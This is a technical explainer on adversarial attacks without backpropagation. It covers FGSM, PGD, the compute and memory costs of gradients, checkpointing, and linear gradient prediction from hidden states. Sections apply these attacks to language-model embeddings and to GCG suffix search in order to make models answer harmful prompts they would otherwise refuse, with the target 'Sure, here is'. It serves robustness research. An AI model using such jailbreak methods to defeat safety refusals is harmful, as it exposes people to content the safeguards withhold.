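# Adversarial attacks without backpropagation: what they save in computation and lose in strength

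## What does a gradient-based attack compute?

An adversarial attack makes a small change to a neural network's input to cause the network to give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Researchers first described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. The change can be too faint for a person to see, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reports that attacked models often give the wrong answer with high confidence. Developers attack their own models to measure robustness and for adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

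Most attacks rely on the input gradient, the derivative of the network's error with respect to its input. For an image, it gives the rate at which the error grows as each pixel brightens. A forward pass first computes the network's output from the input, layer by layer. A backward pass then applies the chain rule at each layer, from the output back to the input (backpropagation). Training uses backpropagation to compute derivatives with respect to the network's weights, which an attack holds fixed.

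The backward pass takes time and memory, and researchers have tried several ways to avoid it. Some methods predict the gradient from the network's internal state or derive a direction from its weights. Others reuse earlier computation, estimate the gradient from extra forward passes, search at random, or prepare a perturbation in advance. All of them replace the same short calculation, which this section describes in full.

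### The attacker's problem

Take a classifier, an input x with d coordinates, and the correct label y. The loss L(x, y) is a single number for how badly the classifier does on x. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), which is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on the right label and grows without limit as that probability falls. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack as a maximisation:

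maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, whose meaning depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, a common setting for images, every colour value on the 0–255 scale may move by up to 8 at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so an ℓ2 budget allows larger changes to a few coordinates or smaller changes to many. A perturbation that moves all d coordinates by ε has ℓ∞ norm ε but ℓ2 norm ε√d, which is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) with ε = 8/255. Image attacks also clip the result so that every pixel keeps a legal value.

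This attack is untargeted, so any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label and lowers its loss or raises its score. The attacker can also replace cross-entropy with another function, and sometimes should. When a classifier is almost certain of the right label, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks until computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found one published defence where the gradient rounded to zero at almost every coordinate. Dividing the network's raw output scores (its logits) by a constant made the attack work again without changing any classification.

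How an attacker can get a gradient depends on their access to the model. White-box access gives the attacker the model's weights and internals, so they can run a backward pass, while black-box access gives them only its outputs. An attack that skips the backward pass still needs white-box access if it uses the model's hidden states or weights.

Two measures of success are common. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works, so it depends on which inputs count as attacked. For example, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026), which attacks language models, excludes every prompt on which the model misbehaves without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so the model's ordinary mistakes also lower it. If the ASR covers only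 inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times (1 − ASR).

### One step

No formula gives the best δ for a deep network. A linear approximation of the loss does have an exact solution. Write g for the input gradient at x. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε; where it is negative, −ε. That gives

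δ = ε · sign(g)

which is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Each coordinate adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The total, the first-order gain, is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates.

The gain formula accounts for much of the damage that invisible changes do. If the average size of a gradient coordinate is m, the gain over d coordinates is εmd, so it grows with d even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. An input to Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, has 268,203 coordinates. The formula is exact for a linear model, and Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a neural network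 trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images.

With an ℓ2 budget the best step points along the gradient itself:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The fast gradient method (FGM) takes the step εg/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient, for a first-order gain of ε‖g‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as "Fast Gradient L2". FGSM moves every pixel equally far, whereas FGM moves each pixel in proportion to its coordinate of the gradient. Both methods follow a rule stated in *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), which chooses the step with the largest inner product with g among all steps of unit length in the chosen norm.

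A third variant, RS-FGSM, begins from a random point. The attacker draws η uniformly from the box of perturbations that the budget allows, computes the gradient at x + η, takes one sign step of size α from there, and clips the result back into the box:

δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇L(x + η, y)), −ε, ε)

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) popularized this variant for adversarial training, with α = 1.25ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) argues that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate, rather than by exploring more of the box. The perturbation is shorter because many coordinates end up inside the box instead of on its edge. At ε = 8/255, its typical ℓ2 length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. In their experiments, training with plain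 FGSM at that smaller step gave practically the same robustness without any randomness.

### Many steps

FGSM would find the best perturbation in the whole box if the gradient were the same everywhere in it, but in deep networks the gradient varies. Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the linear pieces between an input and its FGSM counterpart. The two points lay in different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction. This undercuts Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial examples exist, although the attack based on that explanation works well enough.

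The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α, clipping after every step so that the image stays within ε of the original:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), also called the basic iterative method, applies FGSM repeatedly in small steps. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" used steps of 1 per pixel on the 0–255 scale, with ten steps for ε = 8. On 50,000 ImageNet images, accuracy under the one-step attack stayed about the same until ε reached 32, even though the first-order gain in loss is proportional to ε. The iterative attack fooled the classifier more often, with finer perturbations.

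Projected gradient descent (PGD) is now the standard name for this family, and PGD-K means K steps. "Projected" means that the attack returns to the nearest permitted point after each step, which for an ℓ∞ budget is done by clipping. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues call the name confusing in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), because I-FGSM projects in the same way and the attack of Mądry and colleagues differs from it only in starting at a random point within the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the normalised gradient instead of its sign.

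| Attack | Perturbation or update | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε · sign(g) | 1 | 1 |
| FGM | ε · g / ‖g‖₂ | 1 | 1 |
| RS-FGSM | random start, one sign step of size α, clip | 1 | 1 |
| I-FGSM, K steps | start at x; K sign steps of size α, clip after each | K | K |
| PGD-K | random start; K steps of size α, project after each | K | K |

Every backward pass needs a forward pass first, because the chain rule uses the values the forward pass produced. In every row, checking whether the finished example fools the model takes one more forward pass.

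Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of extra gradient steps on a CIFAR-10 classifier that they had adversarially trained, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The corresponding ASRs on images that the model had classified correctly are roughly 36%, 43% and 48%, so PGD-20 raised the success rate by about a third over FGSM, for twenty times the gradient work. The figures date from 2017 and concern a single defended model; other models show much wider gaps. The same experiments also produced successful perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. The linear approximation wrongly predicts a lower loss for these perturbations, because even an exact gradient describes the loss only near the original image.

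AutoAttack is the usual strong test of a defence. Croce and Hein built it from two self-adjusting versions of PGD, another white-box attack called FAB and the black-box Square Attack, so that nobody has to tune step sizes by hand. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the accuracy of defended models under AutoAttack, and it covered more than 120 of them when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) appeared.

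### What a wrong sign costs

Suppose an input has three coordinates, the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1. FGSM moves the input by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which increases the loss, to first order, by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. If the attacker has only an approximate gradient, with the wrong sign on the last coordinate, the step becomes (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) and the increase is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.06, three quarters of the increase with the exact gradient. If the wrong sign were on the first coordinate instead, the first-order change would be −0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = −0.02, so the attack would slightly reduce the loss.

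The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, build an attack on the fact that the gain of any sign vector splits into separate contributions, one per coordinate. A right sign contributes +ε|gᵢ| and a wrong one −ε|gᵢ|. Let p be the sign agreement weighted by gradient size, that is, the share of ‖g‖₁ that sits in coordinates with the right sign. Then

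gain = ε‖g‖₁ · (p − (1 − p)) = (2p − 1) · ε‖g‖₁

In the example with the last sign wrong, p = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so the step keeps 2p − 1 = 0.75 of the full gain. Random signs give p of about 0.5 and a gain of about zero, which is why random noise is a poor attack. To first order, a sign step with weighted agreement p and budget ε gives the same gain as an exact FGSM step with budget (2p − 1)ε.

For ℓ2 steps, the corresponding number is the cosine similarity between the approximate and true gradients. An FGM step along a direction with cosine similarity 0.4 keeps 40% of the first-order gain.

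A poor gradient estimate is therefore enough when the exact step gains more than the attack needs, and on ordinary image classifiers it gains much more. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images by setting a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and choosing the rest by coin flip. About half of the coin flips were also right, so p was about 0.6 and the step kept about a fifth of the gain. One such step with ε = 0.05 still caused more than 60% of the images to be misclassified. As the formula implies, it also matters which signs are right. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment on three datasets and found that correct signs for the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes were enough to reach a misclassification rate of about 70%.

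These results do not carry over to every model. Adversarial training produces networks that an exact FGSM step barely fools, and a step with a fifth of the gain will not fool them. The fraction 2p − 1 also applies only to a single step within the range where the linear approximation holds, so it does not guarantee where ten imperfect steps in a row will end up.

### The same step on a language model

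Text is discrete, so an attack can't change a word by a small amount. But a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token in an embedding table that holds one vector per token. Everything the model computes from these vectors is continuous. If x stands for the prompt's concatenated embedding vectors, the input gradient exists and every formula above applies unchanged.

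Ciosek and colleagues run FGSM, FGM, RS-FGSM and PGD in this way on prompts that ask for harmful content. In their targeted attack, they take the gradient g of the logit for a chosen target output and add ε · sign(g) to raise that logit. The attack succeeds if the model produces a harmful response where it would otherwise have refused. They tried budgets from 0.001 to 0.02 per coordinate in the ℓ∞ norm and from 0.25 to 5 in the ℓ2 norm.

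Such an attack produces a list of vectors that corresponds to no text. An image with every pixel moved by 8 levels is still an image, which anyone can save and upload. But a token's vector with every coordinate moved by ε will almost certainly match no row of the embedding table, so no typed text would make the model look it up. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can skip the lookup and feed the vectors in directly, but a user of a chat service can't. Embedding-level success rates therefore measure how easily small internal changes overturn a model's refusals, and give little evidence of how often a typed prompt would.

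Attacks that produce text can still use the gradient as a guide. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the prompt and swaps them one at a time. To rate a swap, it substitutes the difference between the two tokens' embeddings for δ in the linear approximation. A single backward pass then gives an estimated change in loss for every token in the vocabulary. GCG uses these estimates only to shortlist swaps, then computes the true loss for a batch of candidates with forward passes and keeps the best. Errors in the gradient estimates therefore sometimes make it miss a good candidate, but they don't affect how it compares the candidates it tests.

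## How much time and memory does the backward pass take?

A backward pass that computes only the input gradient takes about as many operations as a forward pass, so an attacker who skips it saves at most half the computation. The memory saving can be much larger, because backpropagation keeps values that a plain forward pass throws away.

### Counting operations

Take a dense layer y = Wx with n inputs and m outputs. Computing y takes nm multiplications and about as many additions, so 2nm operations per example. In the backward pass, the layer receives δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Two further matrix products are then possible:

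gradient for the layer's input: Wᵀδ (2nm operations)

gradient for the layer's weights: δxᵀ (2nm operations)

The product Wᵀδ gives the gradient for the layer below, and δxᵀ gives the gradient that a training algorithm uses to update W. Training needs both products in every layer except the first, where it doesn't need Wᵀδ, the gradient with respect to the data. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, counted operations this way and checked the count with a profiler. It found that in most deep networks, the backward pass of a training step took about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Activation functions and the loss added very few operations.

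An attack requires Wᵀδ in every layer, including the first, but not the weight gradients δxᵀ. Each matrix product in the forward pass therefore has one counterpart in the backward pass, and FGSM takes about as much computation as two forward passes, or three if the software computes the weight gradients anyway.

One of Epoch AI's test networks has 150,528 inputs (a 224 by 224 colour image), hidden layers of 4,096 and 128 units, and 10 outputs. It has 617 million weights, so a forward pass takes about 1.23 billion operations per image, nearly all of them in the first layer. For that layer, a training step needs only the weight gradient and an attack needs only the input gradient. Each gradient takes roughly 1.23 billion operations, so software that computes both uses 2.47 billion.

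Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, is a partial exception. It multiplies activations by other activations, and the gradient has to reach both, so each forward product needs two backward products even in an attack. These products are a small part of the total computation in a large model with a prompt of a few hundred tokens.

Computing only the input gradient saves less time in practice than the operation counts suggest. Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, timed a forward and backward pass together in PyTorch, a deep learning library. For 64 images on ResNet-101, an image classifier, this took 0.45 seconds with all gradients and 0.37 seconds with the input gradient alone. If time were proportional to work, going from three forward passes' worth to two would have reduced it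 to 0.30 seconds. The input gradient alone took between 77% and 92% of the full time on eight other convolutional networks, and 81% on the language model Llama 3 8B.

This is probably partly because a GPU also spends time moving data, and some layers move a lot of data for few operations. In a companion analysis, Epoch AI estimated that most of the networks it tested used 30% to 75% of the GPU's theoretical speed.

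Removing only the backward pass cuts computation by a factor of two, or three if the software also computes weight gradients, which the attack doesn't need. The saving falls to a factor of 1.5 if the attacker checks the result, because FGSM with a final check takes as much computation as three forward passes, and the same attack without its backward pass takes two. An attack that runs ten times faster than FGSM must get most of its speed from other changes. It may stop the forward pass early and work from a hidden state, reuse results from earlier steps, or apply a perturbation prepared in advance. It may also use the memory freed by removing the backward pass to attack more inputs at once.

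### Why backpropagation stores activations

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order, so the first layer's values have to stay in memory until the end. A forward pass on its own can discard each layer's input as soon as it has computed that layer's output.

The values a backward pass has to store depend on which gradient it computes. For a linear layer with weights W, input x and output gradient δ, the weight gradient is δxᵀ, so training has to store x for every such layer. An attack needs only the input gradient Wᵀδ, which uses the weights already in memory. It still has to store values for nonlinear layers, because their slope depends on their input. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 or 0 and one bit per unit is enough. Smooth activation functions require storing the value itself.

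An attack should therefore need less memory than training. *Moonwalk* (Krylov, Karamzade and Fox, 2024) uses the same saving in a training method that first computes the input gradient, then reconstructs the weight gradients from it in a second forward sweep. Storing only what the input gradient requires cut the memory for the first forward pass by a factor of about two to three.

Standard software may not deliver this saving. In PyTorch 2.2.1, Bhatia and Dangel found that ResNet-101 used 7.83 GiB whether they computed all gradients or only the input gradient, because the convolution layers stored their inputs even when the weight gradients weren't needed. Rewriting those layers reduced memory only to 7.78 GiB, because the ReLUs before them stored the same numbers. Memory fell to 5.24 GiB once the ReLUs stored only which units were positive.

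These measurements used batch normalisation, a rescaling layer, in training mode. Attacks normally run a model in evaluation mode, where that layer is linear, so its input doesn't need to be stored either. In evaluation mode, the rewritten layers reduced the memory for an input gradient from 26.8 to 10.5 GiB on the classifier EfficientNetV2-L, and from 6.8 to 2.0 GiB on the object detector Faster R-CNN. Running time stayed about the same. A better implementation of FGSM would therefore save some of the memory that an attack appears to save by avoiding the backward pass.

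### Trading time for memory

Activation checkpointing stores only some activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, brought the idea to deep learning from the older literature on automatic differentiation. They divide a network of N layers into k segments and store only the input to each segment. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the software runs that segment forward again from its stored input, keeps the N/k activations inside it, computes the gradients and discards them. If all layers are the same size, the number of activations in memory at once is

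k + N/k

which is smallest at k = √N, where it equals 2√N. Every layer runs forward twice, so the price is one extra forward pass.

In one of Bhatia and Dangel's test networks, every layer is a convolution whose output is the same size as its input. A batch of 256 inputs, each with 8 channels of 256 by 256 values, takes up 512 MiB at every layer. Suppose the network has 100 layers, with a ReLU after each. A plain forward pass holds at most three of these arrays at a time (the network's input and the current layer's input and output), or 1.5 GiB. Computing an input gradient requires the following storage in addition to that 1.5 GiB.

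| What the software stores | Stored activations | Cost of one input gradient, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer's output | 50 GiB | 2 |
| Checkpoints for 10 segments of 10 layers | 10 GiB | 3 |
| One byte per ReLU unit | 12.5 GiB | 2 |
| One bit per ReLU unit | 1.6 GiB | 2 |

Storing every intermediate value would overflow a 48 GiB GPU, but with checkpointing the computation could fit on a 16 GiB one. Storing one bit per unit would give the exact gradient with only about twice the memory of a forward pass and no recomputation, but PyTorch used a byte for each true-or-false value when Bhatia and Dangel wrote. Models with smooth activation functions, including many language models, can't use this method and have to rely on checkpointing.

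Checkpointing adds proportionally more computation to an attack than to training. It increases the computation in an attack step by half, from the equivalent of two forward passes to three, and in a training step by a third, from three to four.

Chen and colleagues reduced the memory used by a 1,000-layer residual network from 48 to 7 gigabytes, a factor of about 7. The formula for equal layers gives a factor of 16, but the layers of real networks differ in size. Applying the method again inside each segment reduces the number of stored activations to about log₂N, or 10 for 1,000 layers. The forward work grows by a similar factor, so few people would choose this for an attack they want to run quickly.

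### Checkpointing against methods without backpropagation

Papers that propose replacing backpropagation often compare their methods' memory use only with that of backpropagation without checkpointing. *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares both plain and checkpointed backpropagation with two families of alternatives for fine-tuning language models. Forward-mode differentiation computes the slope of the loss along a random direction during the forward pass, and zeroth-order methods estimate that slope from the difference between two loss values.

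The study covered five text tasks and two that required answering questions about images. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Qwen 2 VL 7B, which also accepts images. In most experiments the researchers froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices called low-rank adapters. They kept these as small as possible to favour the alternatives, whose estimates get noisier as the number of values to estimate grows. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on sorting news articles into four topics, using the basic version of each alternative.

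| Method | Peak memory | Operations per step (trillions) | Steps to convergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpointed backpropagation | 11.7 GB | 434 | 1,500 | 94.2% |
| Forward-mode | 12.2 GB | 432 | 4,800 | 80.5% |
| Zeroth-order | 6.0 GB | 289 | 8,700 | 73.6% |

Plain backpropagation ran out of memory on the 48 GB GPU at the same batch size. Over the whole run, the zeroth-order method used 3.8 times as many operations as checkpointed backpropagation, and the forward-mode method used 3.2 times as many. Averaging over ten random directions per step raised the zeroth-order method's accuracy to 86.7%, but each step took ten times as much computation.

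This is a study of training, and its per-step measurements carry over best to attacks. Because the original weights were frozen, the backward pass computed hardly any weight gradients, much as in an attack. A zeroth-order step takes two forward passes, so one forward pass takes about 144 trillion operations. The checkpointed step takes almost exactly three times as many, for a forward pass, a recomputation and a backward pass for the input gradients. The ratio was the same for Qwen 2 VL but 3.8 for OPT-13B.

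At a batch size small enough for plain backpropagation to run, checkpointing also made each step only about 16% slower, rather than the 50% implied by the operation count. Checkpointing helps less on very small networks. On one with about 25,000 weights, a checkpointed step took 9.8 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 for a plain one, and memory fell only from 243 to 184 MB.

The results on convergence and accuracy apply much less to attacks. Fine-tuning took thousands of noisy steps and had to produce a model that worked on new data, whereas an attack may take one step and succeeds once the model's answer changes. On an undefended image classifier, a step that keeps a fifth of the first-order gain can be enough to change the answer. An attack also needs to estimate one value per input coordinate, rather than one per trainable weight, as in training.

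Panchal and colleagues' objection to using zeroth-order methods on black-box models doesn't apply to adversarial attacks either. They point out that someone without access to a model usually can't perturb its weights, but an attacker perturbs the input, which any user of the model can do.

Their main complaint does apply to attacks. A method claimed to save memory should be compared with a checkpointed exact gradient, because an attacker short of memory would otherwise use one.

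### Exact gradients through very long computations

Attacks on purification defences show what can go wrong without that comparison. Such a defence runs each image through a generative model, in many small, partly random steps, to remove any adversarial perturbation before classifying the image. A white-box attacker needs the gradient through the whole chain of steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) attacks defences that use 100 steps of a diffusion model or 1,500 steps of an energy-based model, and each step runs a neural network. Earlier evaluations often approximated the gradient because the exact one didn't fit in memory.

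MEFA applies checkpointing to whole purification steps. During the forward pass, it saves the image and the random noise at each step in ordinary computer memory. It then works backwards, rebuilding the computation for one step at a time and applying the chain rule. GPU memory use stays constant however long the chain is, and the time roughly doubles. In a test on a 16 GB GPU, standard PGD ran out of memory beyond 150 steps of the energy-based model, while MEFA completed all 1,500. The saved data grows with the number of steps, but a CIFAR-10 image takes only about 12 kilobytes, so 1,500 images and their noise take less than 40 megabytes.

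Du and colleagues attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255 and 100 attack steps, averaging each gradient over 20 random purifications. They tested each resulting example on 50 fresh purifications. Against a diffusion defence based on stochastic differential equations, exact gradients reduced robust accuracy to 42.8%. DiffAttack, an earlier method that uses approximate gradients, left it at 61.6% under the same test. Against a second diffusion defence, robust accuracy was 35.3% with exact gradients and 67.7% with DiffAttack.

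The energy-based defence's accuracy fell furthest, from 49.8% under an attack that replaces the purifier's gradient with that of a simpler function to 6.1% under MEFA. Du and colleagues trained this version of the defence with smooth activation functions. Purification with an energy-based model already follows a gradient, so the attack has to differentiate that gradient. The original defence uses a piecewise linear activation, whose second derivative is zero, so the exact calculation has no advantage on it. The approximate attack left the original model at 53.5%, and MEFA does not show that this figure is too high.

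Approximation didn't always save time. Against the first diffusion defence, MEFA took 18 minutes per image, while the approximate method that the defence's developers had used took 23 on the same hardware. Another approximation, which differentiates through a shortened purification process, took only about 4 minutes but left robust accuracy at 50.6%, 8 percentage points higher than MEFA did. That may be reasonable for a rough check, but 50.6% overstates how robust the defence is.

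### Units of cost

Papers on adversarial attacks measure computation in units that are hard to convert into one another. Those on black-box attacks usually count queries, meaning forward evaluations of the model, while those on white-box attacks often count iterations, which doesn't show how much computation each iteration takes.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) wraps the target model in code that counts every forward and backward pass. It allows each attack a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per input, enough for 1,000 steps of an ordinary gradient attack. The benchmark also records running time and covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks.

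Implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in how many passes they make. DeepFool, for example, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 norm, the Foolbox version averaged 256 forward and 255 backward passes and took 21 seconds. The ART version used 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes, took 318 seconds and found worse perturbations.

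Attacks that use the same number of passes can take very different amounts of time. Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD from the AdvLib library and I-FGSM from Foolbox both used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but PGD took 282 seconds and I-FGSM took 692. Cinà and colleagues measured these times on a shared computing cluster, so small differences mean little, but a factor of 2.5 is probably due to differences in the code.

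AttackBench also gives a rough measure of how much stronger attacks get with more computation. It scores attacks by how close their smallest successful perturbations come to the smallest that any tested attack found, with 100% as a perfect match. On the CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ norm, the weakest FGSM implementation scored 62.9% with 40 forward and 20 backward passes, in 8 seconds. FGSM needed more than one pass of each kind because the benchmark searches for the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack works. I-FGSM scored 94.6% with about 33 times as many passes.

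| Unit | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Black-box attacks, where every call may cost money or attract attention | Backward passes and the attacker's own computation |
| Forward and backward passes | Comparing white-box attacks on the same model | Passes that cover only some of the layers |
| Operations | Comparisons that don't depend on hardware | Time spent moving data, and idle hardware |
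| Seconds | The delay or rental bill that a user faces | Nothing on that machine, but the figure depends on the GPU, batch size and code |
| Peak memory | Whether an attack fits on a GPU, and how many inputs fit at once | Time |

AttackBench counts a forward pass and a backward pass equally. This agrees well with the number of operations in an attack if the software skips the weight gradients, but not if the attack runs only part of the network. AttackBench would count an attack that stops after a third of the layers as one forward pass, even though it uses only about a third of the operations, so a fair comparison with FGSM has to use operations or seconds.

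## Can the gradient be predicted from a forward pass?

A network's hidden state at a given layer is the vector of numbers that the layer passes to the next one. In a language model, every token has its own hidden state. Ciosek and colleagues predict the input gradient from this vector with a linear formula, so the attack needs neither a backward pass nor the later layers of the forward pass. The formula for gradient prediction (GPR) is

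ĝ = Ah + b

where h is the hidden state and ĝ is the predicted gradient. The attacker works out the matrix A and the vector b in advance, from examples with exact gradients.

### Fitting the predictor

The attacker starts with a set of training prompts, each with a target output. A forward and backward pass on each prompt gives the exact gradient of the target's logit with respect to every token's embedding. The attacker saves these gradients together with the hidden states at one layer. Each token position supplies one training pair, a hidden state and its gradient, so a 100-token prompt supplies 100 pairs.

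The attacker can then take up to 30 FGSM steps from each prompt and record new pairs at every perturbed point. Pairs from step k get a weight of γᵏ, with γ between 0.7 and 1. These extra pairs probably matter most for PGD, which needs predictions at points that earlier steps have perturbed.

Next, the attacker divides each token's gradient by the gradient's length. This doesn't change the FGSM step, because dividing by a positive number changes no signs. But the fit no longer distinguishes tokens with large gradients from tokens with small ones. For example, (3, 4) and (0.03, 0.04) both become (0.6, 0.8). The fit then weights sign errors on these two tokens equally, although an error on the first loses a hundred times as much first-order gain as the same error on the second.

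The attacker also standardises the hidden states, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the last step, ridge regression, would favour coordinates that happen to have large values. Ridge regression chooses A and b to minimise

Σ wᵢ‖uᵢ − Arᵢ − b‖² + λ · (sum of the squared coefficients)

where rᵢ is a standardised hidden state, uᵢ the matching unit-length gradient and wᵢ the weight of the pair. The penalty, with λ = 1 in these experiments, keeps the coefficients stable when some hidden coordinates nearly duplicate others. The problem has an exact solution in matrix algebra, so fitting involves no iterative training.

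### Stopping the forward pass early

To attack a new prompt, the attacker runs the model only up to the chosen layer, applies the linear map to each token's hidden state to get the predicted gradient ĝ, and moves the embeddings by ε · sign(ĝ). PGD repeats these steps from each new point.

Because the forward pass stops early, the method can save more than the factor of two that comes from removing the backward pass. Ciosek and colleagues tried layers 9 to 24 and used layer 9 in one experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 36 layers. Running nine layers requires about a quarter of the operations in a forward pass, and exact FGSM requires about two forward passes, so the prediction uses roughly an eighth of the operations of exact FGSM. For this model, A has about 4 million entries, around a twentieth of the weights in a single layer, so applying it adds little computation. A later exit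 gives a richer hidden state but takes longer.

In the version for GCG, the attack that swaps tokens in a suffix, the predicted gradient only helps to choose the shortlist of swaps, so the shortlist only needs to include enough good ones. The predictor takes the layer 18 hidden states of several token positions, joined into one vector. To fit it on suffixes like those that occur during an attack, the researchers ran exact GCG on 80 prompts, saved 26 suffixes from each run, and made seven variants of each by changing one token at random, for a total of 16,640 examples including the originals.

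### Synthetic gradients

The idea of predicting gradients from activations comes from research on training neural networks. A layer normally can't update its weights until all later layers have finished their forward and backward passes. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues removed this wait in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (2016) by attaching a small model to the layer. The small model uses the layer's activations to predict the gradient of the loss with respect to them, so the layer can update its weights immediately. It learns by regression on the true gradient, once that has been computed, or on an estimate built from the next layer's predicted gradient.

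They tested this on handwritten digits, using a six-layer network with a predictor between every pair of layers.

| Gradient passed between layers | Test error |
|---|---|
| Exact, by backpropagation | 1.8% |
| Predicted from activations and the correct label | 1.6% |
| Predicted from activations alone | 4.3% |
| Running average of past gradients | 19.0% |
| None | 21.4% |

The running average barely improved on passing no gradient, so the predictors must have learned something about individual inputs. Among predictors that received the label, linear ones worked best. The predictions were still poor. In one set of measurements, their average cosine similarity with the true gradient was only slightly above zero. Training can tolerate this because errors can partly cancel over its many small steps, but a one-step attack has no later steps to correct a bad direction.

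*Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces* (Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues, 2017) shows that a linear predictor can match the gradient exactly only if the loss is a quadratic function of the activations. This condition suits squared error but not the log loss of a classifier. When a straight line separates two classes, the gradient of the log loss approaches a step function of the model's output, which a linear function cannot match. In the paper's experiments, logistic regression trained with linear gradient predictors failed to reach the best solution. The attack on embeddings should be less affected, because it uses the gradient of a logit, which does not include the step-like factor.

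*Linear Gradient Prediction with Control Variates* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Elenter Litwin, 2025) comes closer to the attack by predicting the weight gradients of a vision transformer with a map that is linear in the last layer's activations. The method assumes that the gradients of different examples lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. If they lie exactly in one, the gradient for the body of the network is a linear function of the last layer's gradient, and the last layer's gradient takes little computation. The map goes out of date as the network learns, so the method refits it periodically.

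The method also corrects the predictions' average error. It computes exact gradients for a fraction f of each batch, measures the average error there, and subtracts it from the predictions for the rest. This removes the bias but adds noise. Suppose f is a quarter, and the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the exact gradients and the same spread. The method's variance formula then gives four times the variance of a full exact batch, the same as discarding the other three quarters of the batch. Predictions of that quality don't help this kind of training, but an FGM step whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the exact gradient keeps half of its first-order gain. An attacker can't use the correction, though, because it fixes only the average over a batch, and each attack needs the gradient for its own input.

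### When the target varies

The gradient of a target's logit depends on the target, but layer 9 computes the same hidden state for a prompt whether the attacker wants the answer to begin with "Sure" or "No". This isn't a problem if every prompt has the same target, because A and b are fitted to that target. In the GCG experiments, the target was always "Sure, here is".

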